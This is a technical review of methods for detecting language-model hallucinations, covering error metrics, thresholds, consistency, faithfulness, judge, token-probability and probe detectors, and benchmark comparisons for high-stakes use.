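# Combining hallucination detectors for high-stakes use: signals, precision and recall, and thresholds

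## What a hallucination detector is and how its errors are counted

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and some of what it writes is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of expressing uncertainty. The paper attributes hallucinations to training and testing, which reward a guess more than an "I don't know".

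A hallucination detector is a program that estimates the risk that a model's answer contains a hallucination. Detectors use different signals: agreement among repeated answers to the same question, support in a source document, another model's assessment, or the probabilities the model assigned to its words and its internal activations. Developers often combine several detectors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Judging whether this works requires a definition of hallucination and a way to count the combined detector's errors, and published studies differ on both.

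### False answers and unsupported answers

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, machine translation researchers first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. In summarization research, a summary hallucinated if it contained material that the document did not support, even if the material was true. As models improved, the word came to cover factual error in general. To show how these senses can conflict, Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering might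 not, because it is true.

Many researchers now distinguish factuality (agreement with real-world facts) from faithfulness (support from the source). In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define and measure hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that an answer can have either property without the other.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the 2024 versions of several commercial legal research tools. One of them, Lexis+ AI, gave the "undue burden" standard from the abortion case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned, and followed that decision's description of *Casey*. The genuine citation made the mistake harder to spot.

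An answer can also be true but cite a source that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues give the hypothetical answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case on police questioning. They count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it falsely claims support from a source.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual correctness as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. If a user instead supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks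 where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games really were in Paris.

Their distinction helps developers choose a remedy, because teaching a model to abstain does not give it newer facts. It is less useful to a doctor who acts on an outdated answer. For high-stakes use, it is more practical to define a hallucination widely, as content that is false or that the given source does not support. An answer is sound if it has neither fault.

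How much a detector can check depends on how people use the model. In closed-book use, the model answers from what it learned in training. In grounded use, it should base its answer on a supplied document. That document often comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt. For example, a closed-book model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* has to recall it, while a grounded model can read it in the retrieved record.

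A closed-book detector has no document to compare with the answer, so it must rely on indirect signs. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) study this setting in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* ("UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification). A grounded detector can compare the answer with a document, but this only tests faithfulness. According to the judge model's prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for evaluating question answering in companies, faithfulness "measures grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness". The judge splits the answer into claims, gives one point for each supported claim and half a point for each partly supported one, and divides the total by the number of claims. An answer with three supported claims and one partly supported claim scores 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document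 can score 1.

### From a score to a flag

Most detectors produce a number. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, each method gives every response one score, and a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) uses the opposite scale, converting every signal into a confidence score between 0 and 1, where a low score suggests a hallucination.

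A threshold turns the score into a decision: on a risk scale, the detector flags every answer that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more sound answers. The resulting pair of error rates is the detector's operating point. Developers usually set the threshold on labelled answers, and careful ones then test it on different answers. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a benchmark of lightweight detectors, set each threshold on 1,000 labelled examples and applied it unchanged to another 2,000. Belikova and Rykov treat setting the threshold as part of what a study measures, so in their view a published score describes a detector together with its benchmark and decision rule.

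When a detector flags an answer, the system must act on it by blocking the answer, having the model generate a new one, retrieving evidence and trying again, or sending the answer to a person. Bouchard and Chauhan measured how blocking affects accuracy for Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. The model was right 28% of the time on NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions. Their best consistency detector, which samples several answers and looks for disagreement, gave some answers a confidence above 0.6, and 63% of those were right. This is a large gain, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how many correct answers the filter withheld.

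Some detectors judge whole answers and others judge single claims, and the hallucination rate also depends on which is counted. In the long-form tests of Chauhan and colleagues, an answer averaged about 32 claims. If each claim had a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the rate would be 2% counted by claim, but about 48% of such answers would contain at least one false claim.

### One table of errors

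Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them contain a hallucination. The prevalence, meaning the share of all answers that contain a hallucination, is 10%. A detector with an invented but unremarkable performance might sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 80 (true positives) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Sound answer | 90 (false alarms) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
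| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 80 / 100 = 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of sound answers that it flags, here 90 / 900 = 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, here 80 / 170 = 47%. The detector flags only one sound answer in ten, but there are nine times as many sound answers as hallucinations, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Precision would be even lower if hallucinations were rarer.

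Accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector classifies 890 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It also equals 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + misses + false alarms), which for this table is 160 / (160 + 20 + 90) = 0.593. F1 therefore gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight.

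Because F1 weights precision and recall equally, it can stay almost the same while the number of missed hallucinations rises sharply. If a stricter threshold flags only 50 of the hallucinations and 18 of the sound answers, recall drops to 50%, the false-alarm rate drops to 2% and precision rises to 74%. F1 is 0.595, practically unchanged, but the number of missed hallucinations has risen from 20 to 50. By another common criterion, the Youden index (recall minus the false-alarm rate), the looser threshold is clearly better, at 0.70 against 0.48. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* used this index to pick its thresholds. Neither formula accounts for how much harm a missed hallucination would do in a particular hospital or law firm.

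### Measures that need no threshold

To compare detectors before choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound answer, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the detector puts 81,000 of them in the right order.

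AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no operator would tolerate, and ignores how common hallucinations are. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that the ROC curve can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, and suggests the precision-recall curve for rare events. In the example, the 90 false alarms appear as a precision of 47% on the precision-recall curve, but as a false-alarm rate of only 10% on the ROC curve. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of detection methods, reports the area under both curves, partly because sound answers may outnumber hallucinations.

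The area under the precision-recall curve means little without the prevalence, because random guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. For one model, MedGemma-4B, the detection method RadFlag reached a precision-recall area of 73%. But that model hallucinated on 76.5% of the questions, so random scores would have done slightly better. RadFlag's AUROC was 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

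Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration is about whether the scores match how often hallucinations occur. If a detector assigns a 30% risk to many answers, about 30% of those answers should be hallucinations. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated risk, finds the gap between the average stated risk and the observed share of hallucinations in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *HalluScan* (2026), another detection benchmark, uses ten bins.

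Suppose the 1,000 answers fall into two bins. The first has 800 answers with an average stated risk of 5%, and 40 of them (5%) are hallucinations. The second has 200 answers with an average stated risk of 60%, but only 60 of them (30%) are hallucinations. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, which is good by the standards of the field. Chauhan and colleagues report values no higher than this for their best ensembles, which combine several detectors' scores into one. But a low ECE can come mostly from the many easy answers, even when, as here, the stated risk is double the true risk for the answers a reviewer would look at.

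A detector can rank answers well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every score of a well-calibrated detector doesn't change its AUROC, but the scores then understate the risk by half. In the example, where 10% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that assigns a 10% risk to every answer would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Which class is positive

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which class is called "positive", and papers differ on this. For a detector the natural choice is the hallucination, as in the table above. *DECK* (2026), a study that sorts hallucinations by consistency and confidence, explicitly makes this choice. Bouchard and Chauhan label a hallucination as 1 when they set up the problem, but in their experiments they label correct answers as 1 and incorrect ones as 0, according to a footnote. Their recall is therefore the share of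 correct answers that the detector accepts, and their precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Treating sound answers as the positive class raises F1 from 0.59 to 0.94 on the same 1,000 answers, with a recall of 810 / 900 = 90% and a precision of 810 / 830 = 98%. A detector that flagged nothing would have an even higher F1, 0.95. Bouchard and Chauhan also treat correct answers as the positive class. Their best consistency detector has an F1 of 0.89 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered about 70% of those problems correctly, so accepting every answer would already give an F1 of 0.82.

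The convention can even change within one paper. Chauhan and colleagues code a hallucinated answer as 1, but for single claims they say the label shows whether the claim "is supported". Reversing both the labels and the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but changes the area under the precision-recall curve.

### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when a missed hallucination can do serious harm. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) write that errors in drug doses, drug interactions and diagnostic criteria can threaten a patient's life, and that patients often lack the knowledge to check what they read. For law, Magesh and colleagues mention the New York lawyer who faced sanctions after citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

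A detector shouldn't flag every slightly doubtful answer, because false alarms also do harm. How much depends on what happens after the flag. If the system blocks flagged answers, 90 people in the example lose a sound answer, and some of them may have needed it quickly. If it sends them to a reviewer who spends five minutes on each, the 170 flags take about 14 hours, including seven and a half hours on answers with nothing wrong. A reviewer who finds that more than half the flags are false may also start approving flagged answers without checking them, and hallucinations would then reach users even though the detector flags 80% of them. Bouchard and Chauhan leave the threshold to the people who run the system, since it depends on how serious they consider a miss relative to a false alarm.

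## How each kind of detector scores an answer

The kinds of detector differ in how they compute a risk score, how much they cost, what access to the model they need, and whether they need labeled training examples.

### Consistency detectors

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Consistency detectors rely on the idea that a model repeats what it has learned well, while made-up details change from one attempt to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested this idea on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Prompting a language model to compare each passage with other answers to the same prompt worked best, but took a lot of computation. Later benchmarks mostly use an entailment model instead, a small classifier that estimates the probabilities that one text (the premise)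 entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

*OpenHalDet* computes the entailment version, SelfCheck-NLI, in four steps:

1. The model answers the question, then produces five more answers with the randomness turned up.
2. A program splits the original answer into sentences.
3. For each sentence and each extra answer, the entailment model estimates the probability that the extra answer contradicts the sentence.
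4. The program averages these probabilities for each sentence. The highest average becomes the risk score of the whole answer.

If the averages for a three-sentence answer are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70, the risk score is 0.70. Other studies use the same name or idea with a different formula. Bouchard and Chauhan compare whole answers instead of sentences, run the entailment model in both directions and average the results. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, an audit of detectors on small models meant for phones and laptops, use the share of samples that contradict the answer. The versions that need the least compute skip the entailment model and measure how many words the answers have in common.

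Semantic entropy looks at how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* applied it to hallucinations. The program puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

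H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. Dividing the actual entropy by this maximum gives a risk score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bouchard and Chauhan subtract this score from 1 to get a confidence score of 0.61.

This score describes the question more than the answer. It is 0.39 whether the user receives "Canberra" or "Melbourne". A score that compares the delivered answer with the other nine would distinguish the two cases, because four of the nine disagree with "Canberra" and all nine disagree with "Melbourne".

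The grouping rule also affects the entropy. Suppose one of the six correct answers adds that Canberra was founded in 1913. That answer entails the shorter ones, but they don't entail it, so it forms its own group. The entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.17, even though six answers still name Canberra as the capital.

With few samples, the score is coarse. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so a score based on counts has only seven possible values, and an operator can't fine-tune a threshold between them. OpenHalDet gets a finer scale by weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it, but this requires access to those probabilities.

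Producing the extra answers takes most of the computation. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes 5 to 10 times as much as producing a single answer. The paper found that much of this work is redundant. When Llama-2-7B answered a question repeatedly, more than 70% of the pairs of answers began with the same words. The paper's method stores and reuses the computation for these shared openings. It also reduces the randomness of words that add little to the meaning, so that more of the text repeats. Together, these changes made generation up to three times faster without lowering AUROC. The entailment checks take less computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so grouping them takes at most 90 checks.

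### Faithfulness detectors

Entailment models can also compare an answer with a source document. *HalluScan* describes a typical procedure. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a search step finds the most relevant source passage for each one. The entailment model then estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. The risk score is 1 minus the average of these probabilities:

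risk = 1 − (1/N) Σ P(passage entails claim)

Here N is the number of claims. Other detectors use the lowest probability instead of the average, which can give a very different score. Suppose a hospital's discharge letter tells a patient to take a drug twice a day, stop taking aspirin and come back in two weeks. A model summarizes the letter correctly but adds that the patient should double the next dose after missing one. The entailment probabilities for the summary's four claims are 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10. Their average is 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.25. The lowest is 0.10, which gives a risk of 0.90.

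Averaging hides a bad claim more as the answer gets longer. With eleven claims at a probability of 0.97 and one at 0.10, the averaged risk falls to 0.10, while the risk based on the lowest probability stays at 0.90. One dangerous sentence is enough to harm a patient, so using the lowest probability seems the natural choice.

But with the minimum, a single mistake by the entailment model can cause a false alarm. If the model wrongly gives a low probability to 3% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, about 31% of fully supported twelve-claim answers will contain at least one low value. A developer who uses the minimum therefore needs a very reliable entailment model, or a second check on the claims it marks as unsupported.

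A detector's score also depends on whether it measures support or contradiction. In the discharge example, the letter contains nothing about missed doses. An entailment model might give the added claim a 10% chance of entailment, a 5% chance of contradiction and an 85% chance of neither. A detector that measures contradiction, as SelfCheck-NLI does, would not flag the claim. A faithfulness detector should therefore require entailment, because a claim can be unsupported without contradicting the source.

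When there is no source document, the detector can search for evidence. HalluScan's retrieval version finds five passages for each claim and multiplies each passage's entailment probability by its relevance. The claim's score is the highest product. A claim can pass if any one passage supports it, but a true claim fails if the search misses the right page or the proof is spread over two passages.

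Faithfulness checking doesn't require generating repeated answers. Comparing each of 12 claims with each of five passages takes 60 checks by a small model, plus a call to a language model to extract the claims. HalluScan counts the method as needing no extra language model passes, although its description includes that extraction step.

### Judges

A judge is a language model that assesses an answer. Bouchard and Chauhan show the judge the question and the proposed answer, and instruct it to reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". They convert these replies into confidence scores of 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. An operator can flag only the "Incorrect" answers, or flag the "I am not sure" answers as well, but can't set a threshold in between if the first option misses too many hallucinations and the second raises too many false alarms.

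Asking the model to state its confidence allows finer scores. OpenHalDet asks for a number between 0 and 1 and subtracts it from 1 to get the risk. If the program can't read the reply, it assigns 0.5. In HalluScan, the model reasons about its answer and rates each claim from 1 to 10, and the program averages the ratings.

A detector with access to token probabilities can score an answer using the probability the model assigned to its verdict. Suppose a judge replies "Correct" to two answers, with a probability of 0.95 for that word in the first case and 0.55 in the second. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives risk scores of 0.05 and 0.45, even though the written verdicts are identical. OpenHalDet calls this method self-evaluation because the model that wrote the answer also judges it.

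The judge can be the same model that wrote the answer or a different one. When Bouchard and Chauhan tested both options on answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro, self-judging had the higher F1 on three datasets and the external judge on the other three. Neither worked well. On the arithmetic problems of SVAMP, the better judge had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above guessing, while semantic entropy reached 0.88. However, the models in this study, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are long outdated, and Bouchard and Chauhan suggest that newer judges may do better.

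Results with newer models support this. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, which answered questions from four datasets and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether their own answers were right. The paper reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting hallucinations and for detecting sound answers. For Mistral-7B, the self-judge averaged 47%, against 66% for SelfCheckGPT with 15 samples. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the self-judge was slightly ahead, at 69.4% against 68.5%, and used one extra call instead of 15.

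There is less evidence on how well a strong external judge, such as a leading model, can assess a weaker model's answers. OpenHalDet did not test a separate judge, and HalluScan ran all its experiments on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory, which is too little for a large one.

### Token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Detectors can use these probabilities with almost no extra computation, but many providers don't make them available.

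Suppose the four tokens in an answer have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95. Their product is 0.24. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so most detectors correct for length by taking the geometric mean, here the fourth root of 0.24, or 0.70. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, about 1.42, and higher perplexity means higher risk. A detector can also use the lowest token probability, 0.30.

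Choosing between the geometric mean and the minimum token probability is similar to choosing between the average and the minimum in faithfulness checking. In a 40-token answer with 39 probabilities of 0.95 and one of 0.30, the geometric mean is 0.92 and the minimum is 0.30. The low-probability token may be the most important name or date, or it may be a harmless choice between two synonyms. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the minimum had the higher F1 on the four multiple-choice and factual question sets, while the geometric mean did better on the two sets of math problems.

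### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize hallucinations from these numbers. Azaria and Mitchell introduced one of the best-known probes, SAPLMA, in 2023. OpenHalDet's version feeds activations from the model's last layer into a small neural network with two hidden layers. The network trains on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated and outputs the probability that an answer is hallucinated.

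Once trained, a probe takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate extra answers. But it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. It may also learn features of its training data that don't carry over to other questions. Mi and colleagues checked for this on Llama-3.1-8B by training SAPLMA on three datasets and testing it on the fourth. The table shows macro F1 in percent.

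| | TriviaQA | MMLU | NQ-Open | HaluEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAPLMA, trained on the same dataset | 77 | 70 | 73 | 76 |
| SAPLMA, trained on the other three | 74 | 56 | 66 | 67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, no training | 76 | 60 | 70 | 74 |

The probe is more accurate than SelfCheckGPT on all four datasets, but only when it has trained on similar questions. Otherwise, it is less accurate on all four. Mi and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT a slight advantage by setting its threshold on examples from the dataset they were testing. Even so, a hospital that trains a probe on general trivia shouldn't expect it to reach the published accuracy on questions about the hospital's own patients.

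### How single detectors compare

OpenHalDet, the broadest of the recent comparisons, tests 16 detectors on the same answers from 17 datasets, covering question answering, summarization, math, code and tool use. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, and the benchmark excluded refusals. The table shows the average AUROC of seven detectors for four models. The running times come from a separate run with Llama-3.2-3B and include generating extra answers.

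| Detector | Extra generations per answer | Seconds per 100 answers | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 11 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 174 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | 5 | 441 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 444 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
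| SAPLMA probe | 0 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND probe | 0 | 84 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

A probe scored highest for every model, but these probes had trained on examples from the same datasets, the condition that favored probes in Mi and colleagues' experiment. The best detector that needs no training was a version of SelfCheckGPT based on word similarity for Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B, and self-evaluation for both Qwen models. Using more computation didn't reliably help, since perplexity beat semantic entropy for all four models with about a hundredth as much.

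The weakest results may be too high. OpenHalDet used the test data to decide whether a high or a low value of each score should count as risky, so no detector could end up below 0.5. In practice, an operator has to make that choice in advance and could get it wrong.

Performance varied more between tasks than between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheck-NLI reached an AUROC of 0.92 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on HumanEval, which consists of programming problems. For Qwen3-14B, self-evaluation reached 0.998 on SVAMP but only 0.54, close to guessing, on RAGTruth, where the model answers from retrieved documents. No detector exceeded 0.70 on summarization for any of the four models. Developers would normally use a faithfulness detector for RAGTruth and summarization, but OpenHalDet did not include one that checks answers against the source.

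HalluScan did include such a detector, but its test was much smaller. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 150 questions. Across all 600 answers, the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence, 0.64 for consistency, 0.58 for entailment against a source, 0.53 for semantic entropy, 0.51 for a judge and 0.45 for retrieval with entailment. The 0.58 is weak evidence of how well entailment works in grounded use, because two of the three question sets, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, come without source passages.

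The order of the top two detectors depends on the averaging method. If each combination of model and question set counts equally, consistency overtakes stated confidence, at 0.69 against 0.63. This average gives a lot of weight to ARC-Challenge, where consistency had an AUROC of 0.93. But only 5 of the 200 answers in that set were hallucinations, and all five came from the same model.

HalluScan also found that semantic entropy, the judge and retrieval gave higher risk scores to correct answers than to hallucinations, so it reversed all three scores. It suggests that this happened with semantic entropy because small models often repeat the same popular misconception but word their correct answers in more varied ways. Reversing the retrieval score raised its AUROC from 0.38 to 0.62 on the TruthfulQA questions, but over all 600 answers the reversed AUROC was 0.45, which implies that the original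 was better, at 0.55. A developer therefore needs labelled examples even for a detector that requires no training, at least to check that higher scores indicate hallucinations.

Mittal and Mittal tested whether a ranking of detectors on one model holds for another. They ran two 3-billion-parameter models, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on small devices, on 200 TriviaQA questions each. Detectors that need repeated answers used five samples. The table shows AUROC with 95% confidence intervals. Token margin is a length-corrected score based on the model's token probabilities.

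| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word overlap between answers | 0.84 (0.75–0.91) | 0.87 (0.77–0.97) |
| SelfCheck-NLI | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | 0.86 (0.72–0.96) |
| Token margin | 0.72 (0.57–0.84) | 0.89 (0.82–0.95) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 (0.50–0.86) | 0.89 (0.80–0.96) |

Semantic entropy ranked last of the four detectors for Llama and first for Qwen. The two rankings had a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts". That conclusion is too strong for so little data. Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so a single correct answer accounts for a fifth of Qwen's AUROC. With only four detectors, two random rankings would disagree at least this much one time in six. The result shows that simple word overlap can do about as well as more elaborate methods on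 short answers. OpenHalDet has far more data and gives stronger evidence that rankings change between models.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they implement the detectors. Semantic entropy reached 0.88 on SVAMP in Bouchard and Chauhan's study but only 0.50 to 0.69 in OpenHalDet. Bouchard and Chauhan compared 16 answers per question, while OpenHalDet compared five, used a different entailment model, and told the models to reason step by step. Two long solutions may not entail each other even if they end in the same number, so the detector could put them in different groups and wrongly count them as disagreeing. Comparing only the final numbers would avoid this.

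The labels can matter as much as the detector. When Mittal and Mittal ran the same four detectors on TruthfulQA, the AUROCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59. A common automatic method had labelled these answers by counting the words shared with the reference answers. It marked about 60% of them as correct, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. Mittal and Mittal blame the labels for the low scores. Developers who compare detectors on their own data should first check a sample of the labels by hand.

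It is also unclear how far these results apply to larger models. OpenHalDet tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven of its datasets. On TriviaQA, SelfCheck-NLI had an AUROC of 0.72 with the 70B model and 0.92 with Llama-3.1-8B, while self-evaluation differed little (0.86 and 0.88).

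## Which hallucinations each detector misses

Combining two detectors helps only if they miss different hallucinations. Suppose each catches 80 out of 100 hallucinations. Together they still catch 80 if both miss the same 20, but they can catch all 100 if they miss different ones. A developer can't tell which is the case from each detector's recall alone.

### Four kinds of error

*DECK* sorts hallucinations by how consistently the model answers when asked the same question repeatedly and how much probability it assigns to the words it writes. Splitting each measurement into high and low gives four kinds of error, whose initials spell "DECK".

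| Kind | Repeated answers | Token confidence | Invented example | Detectors that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Differ | High | Asked who wrote a forgotten radio play, the model names a different writer each time, always in a fluent, high-probability sentence. | Consistency, judge |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Asked which planet is hottest, the model always answers Mercury. (It is Venus.) | Independent judge only |
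| Confabulation | Differ | Low | Asked when an obscure botanist was born, the model answers 1809, 1826 and 1841, giving each date a low probability. | Consistency, token probability, judge |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Asked how many steps a village tower has, the model always answers about 300, but in hesitant, low-probability wording. | Token probability, judge |

The last column follows from how the detectors work. A consistency detector uses agreement as a sign of truth, so it misses Entrenched and Knotted errors. A token-probability detector uses high probability as a sign of truth, so it misses Entrenched and Drift errors. A judge assesses the content itself, so it could in principle catch all four kinds, unless it shares a misconception with the model it is checking.

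Drift can occur even when token confidence is high. A model that gives an answer a 90% probability should repeat it about nine times in ten, but token confidence is often an average over the whole sentence, not the probability of the answer. The average can stay high even if the one token that determines the writer's name has a low probability, and the next sample will then probably name someone else. A detector that used the lowest token probability would flag the answer, so how an error is classified depends partly on the formula used to measure confidence.

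### How the taxonomy performed in tests

DECK tested the taxonomy on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, HaluEval, PopQA (questions about people and things of known popularity) and SelfAware (here, only questions with no known answer). For each model on each question set, it computed six scores from consistency detectors, five from token-probability detectors and four from judges. It then took the score with the highest AUROC from each family, set its threshold to maximize the Youden index, and counted the hallucinations that one family caught and another missed.

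On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B gave 205 wrong answers. The consistency detector caught 142 of them and the token-probability detector caught 147. They disagreed on 51 (25%), of which the consistency detector caught 23 and the token-probability detector caught 28. Both missed 35. The study's counts imply that flagging an answer when either detector flags it would raise recall from 72%, the token-probability detector's rate, to 83%. It would also raise the false-alarm rate from 22% to 32%, because the detectors disagree about correct answers too.

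Across the 12 pairings, a judge and a detector from another family disagreed on between 4% and 57% of hallucinations. High disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the two detectors complement each other, because two detectors that each flagged half of the hallucinations at random would disagree on 50% of them. The 57% comes from Gemini-2.5-Flash on TriviaQA, where the best detector in each family had an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.67.

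For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements between the consistency detector and the judge involved Entrenched or Knotted errors. The judge caught these errors and the consistency detector missed them, as the taxonomy predicts.

Other results suggest that a judge can't catch every kind of hallucination. The consistency score defines the categories, so the consistency detector flags all Drift and Confabulation errors by definition. When the two detectors disagree about one of these errors, the judge must have missed it. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on TriviaQA, the detectors disagreed on half of the hallucinations, and about 80% of those disagreements were Confabulation errors. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, therefore missed Confabulation errors that made up about 40% of all the hallucinations, even though repeated sampling exposed them.

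According to the conference abstract *The DECK Taxonomy*, most teams use only a judge. It recommends first measuring how often the detector families disagree on a small validation set, which would reveal gaps like this one.

DECK also predicted that PopQA questions about rarely viewed subjects would produce Confabulation, and this was the largest category for all three models, with 38% to 50% of answers. But GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash gave about 30% of their answers to these questions confidently and repeatedly. DECK attributes this to the models sometimes falling back on the most common answer to a type of question, such as "politician" when asked for someone's occupation.

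The study's prediction for popular subjects was Entrenched errors, and 53% to 87% of answers about those subjects were both consistent and confident. This is weak support for the prediction because the percentages include correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and confident.

The study is also limited to questions with short answers, whereas a long answer can contain several kinds of error at once. It also set its thresholds on the same answers it then classified. When it set them on separate answers, the share of answers in a category changed by up to 12 percentage points, although the largest category stayed the same in 11 of 12 comparisons.

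### Errors that a model repeats

Entrenched errors are especially dangerous because both consistency and token-probability detectors miss them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied similar errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

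| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three training-free methods when a model's wrong answers vary across samples, but it is no better than guessing when the model repeats the same wrong answer. The probe is also less accurate on repeated errors, though it still works fairly well. A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of these two kinds of error in the test set.

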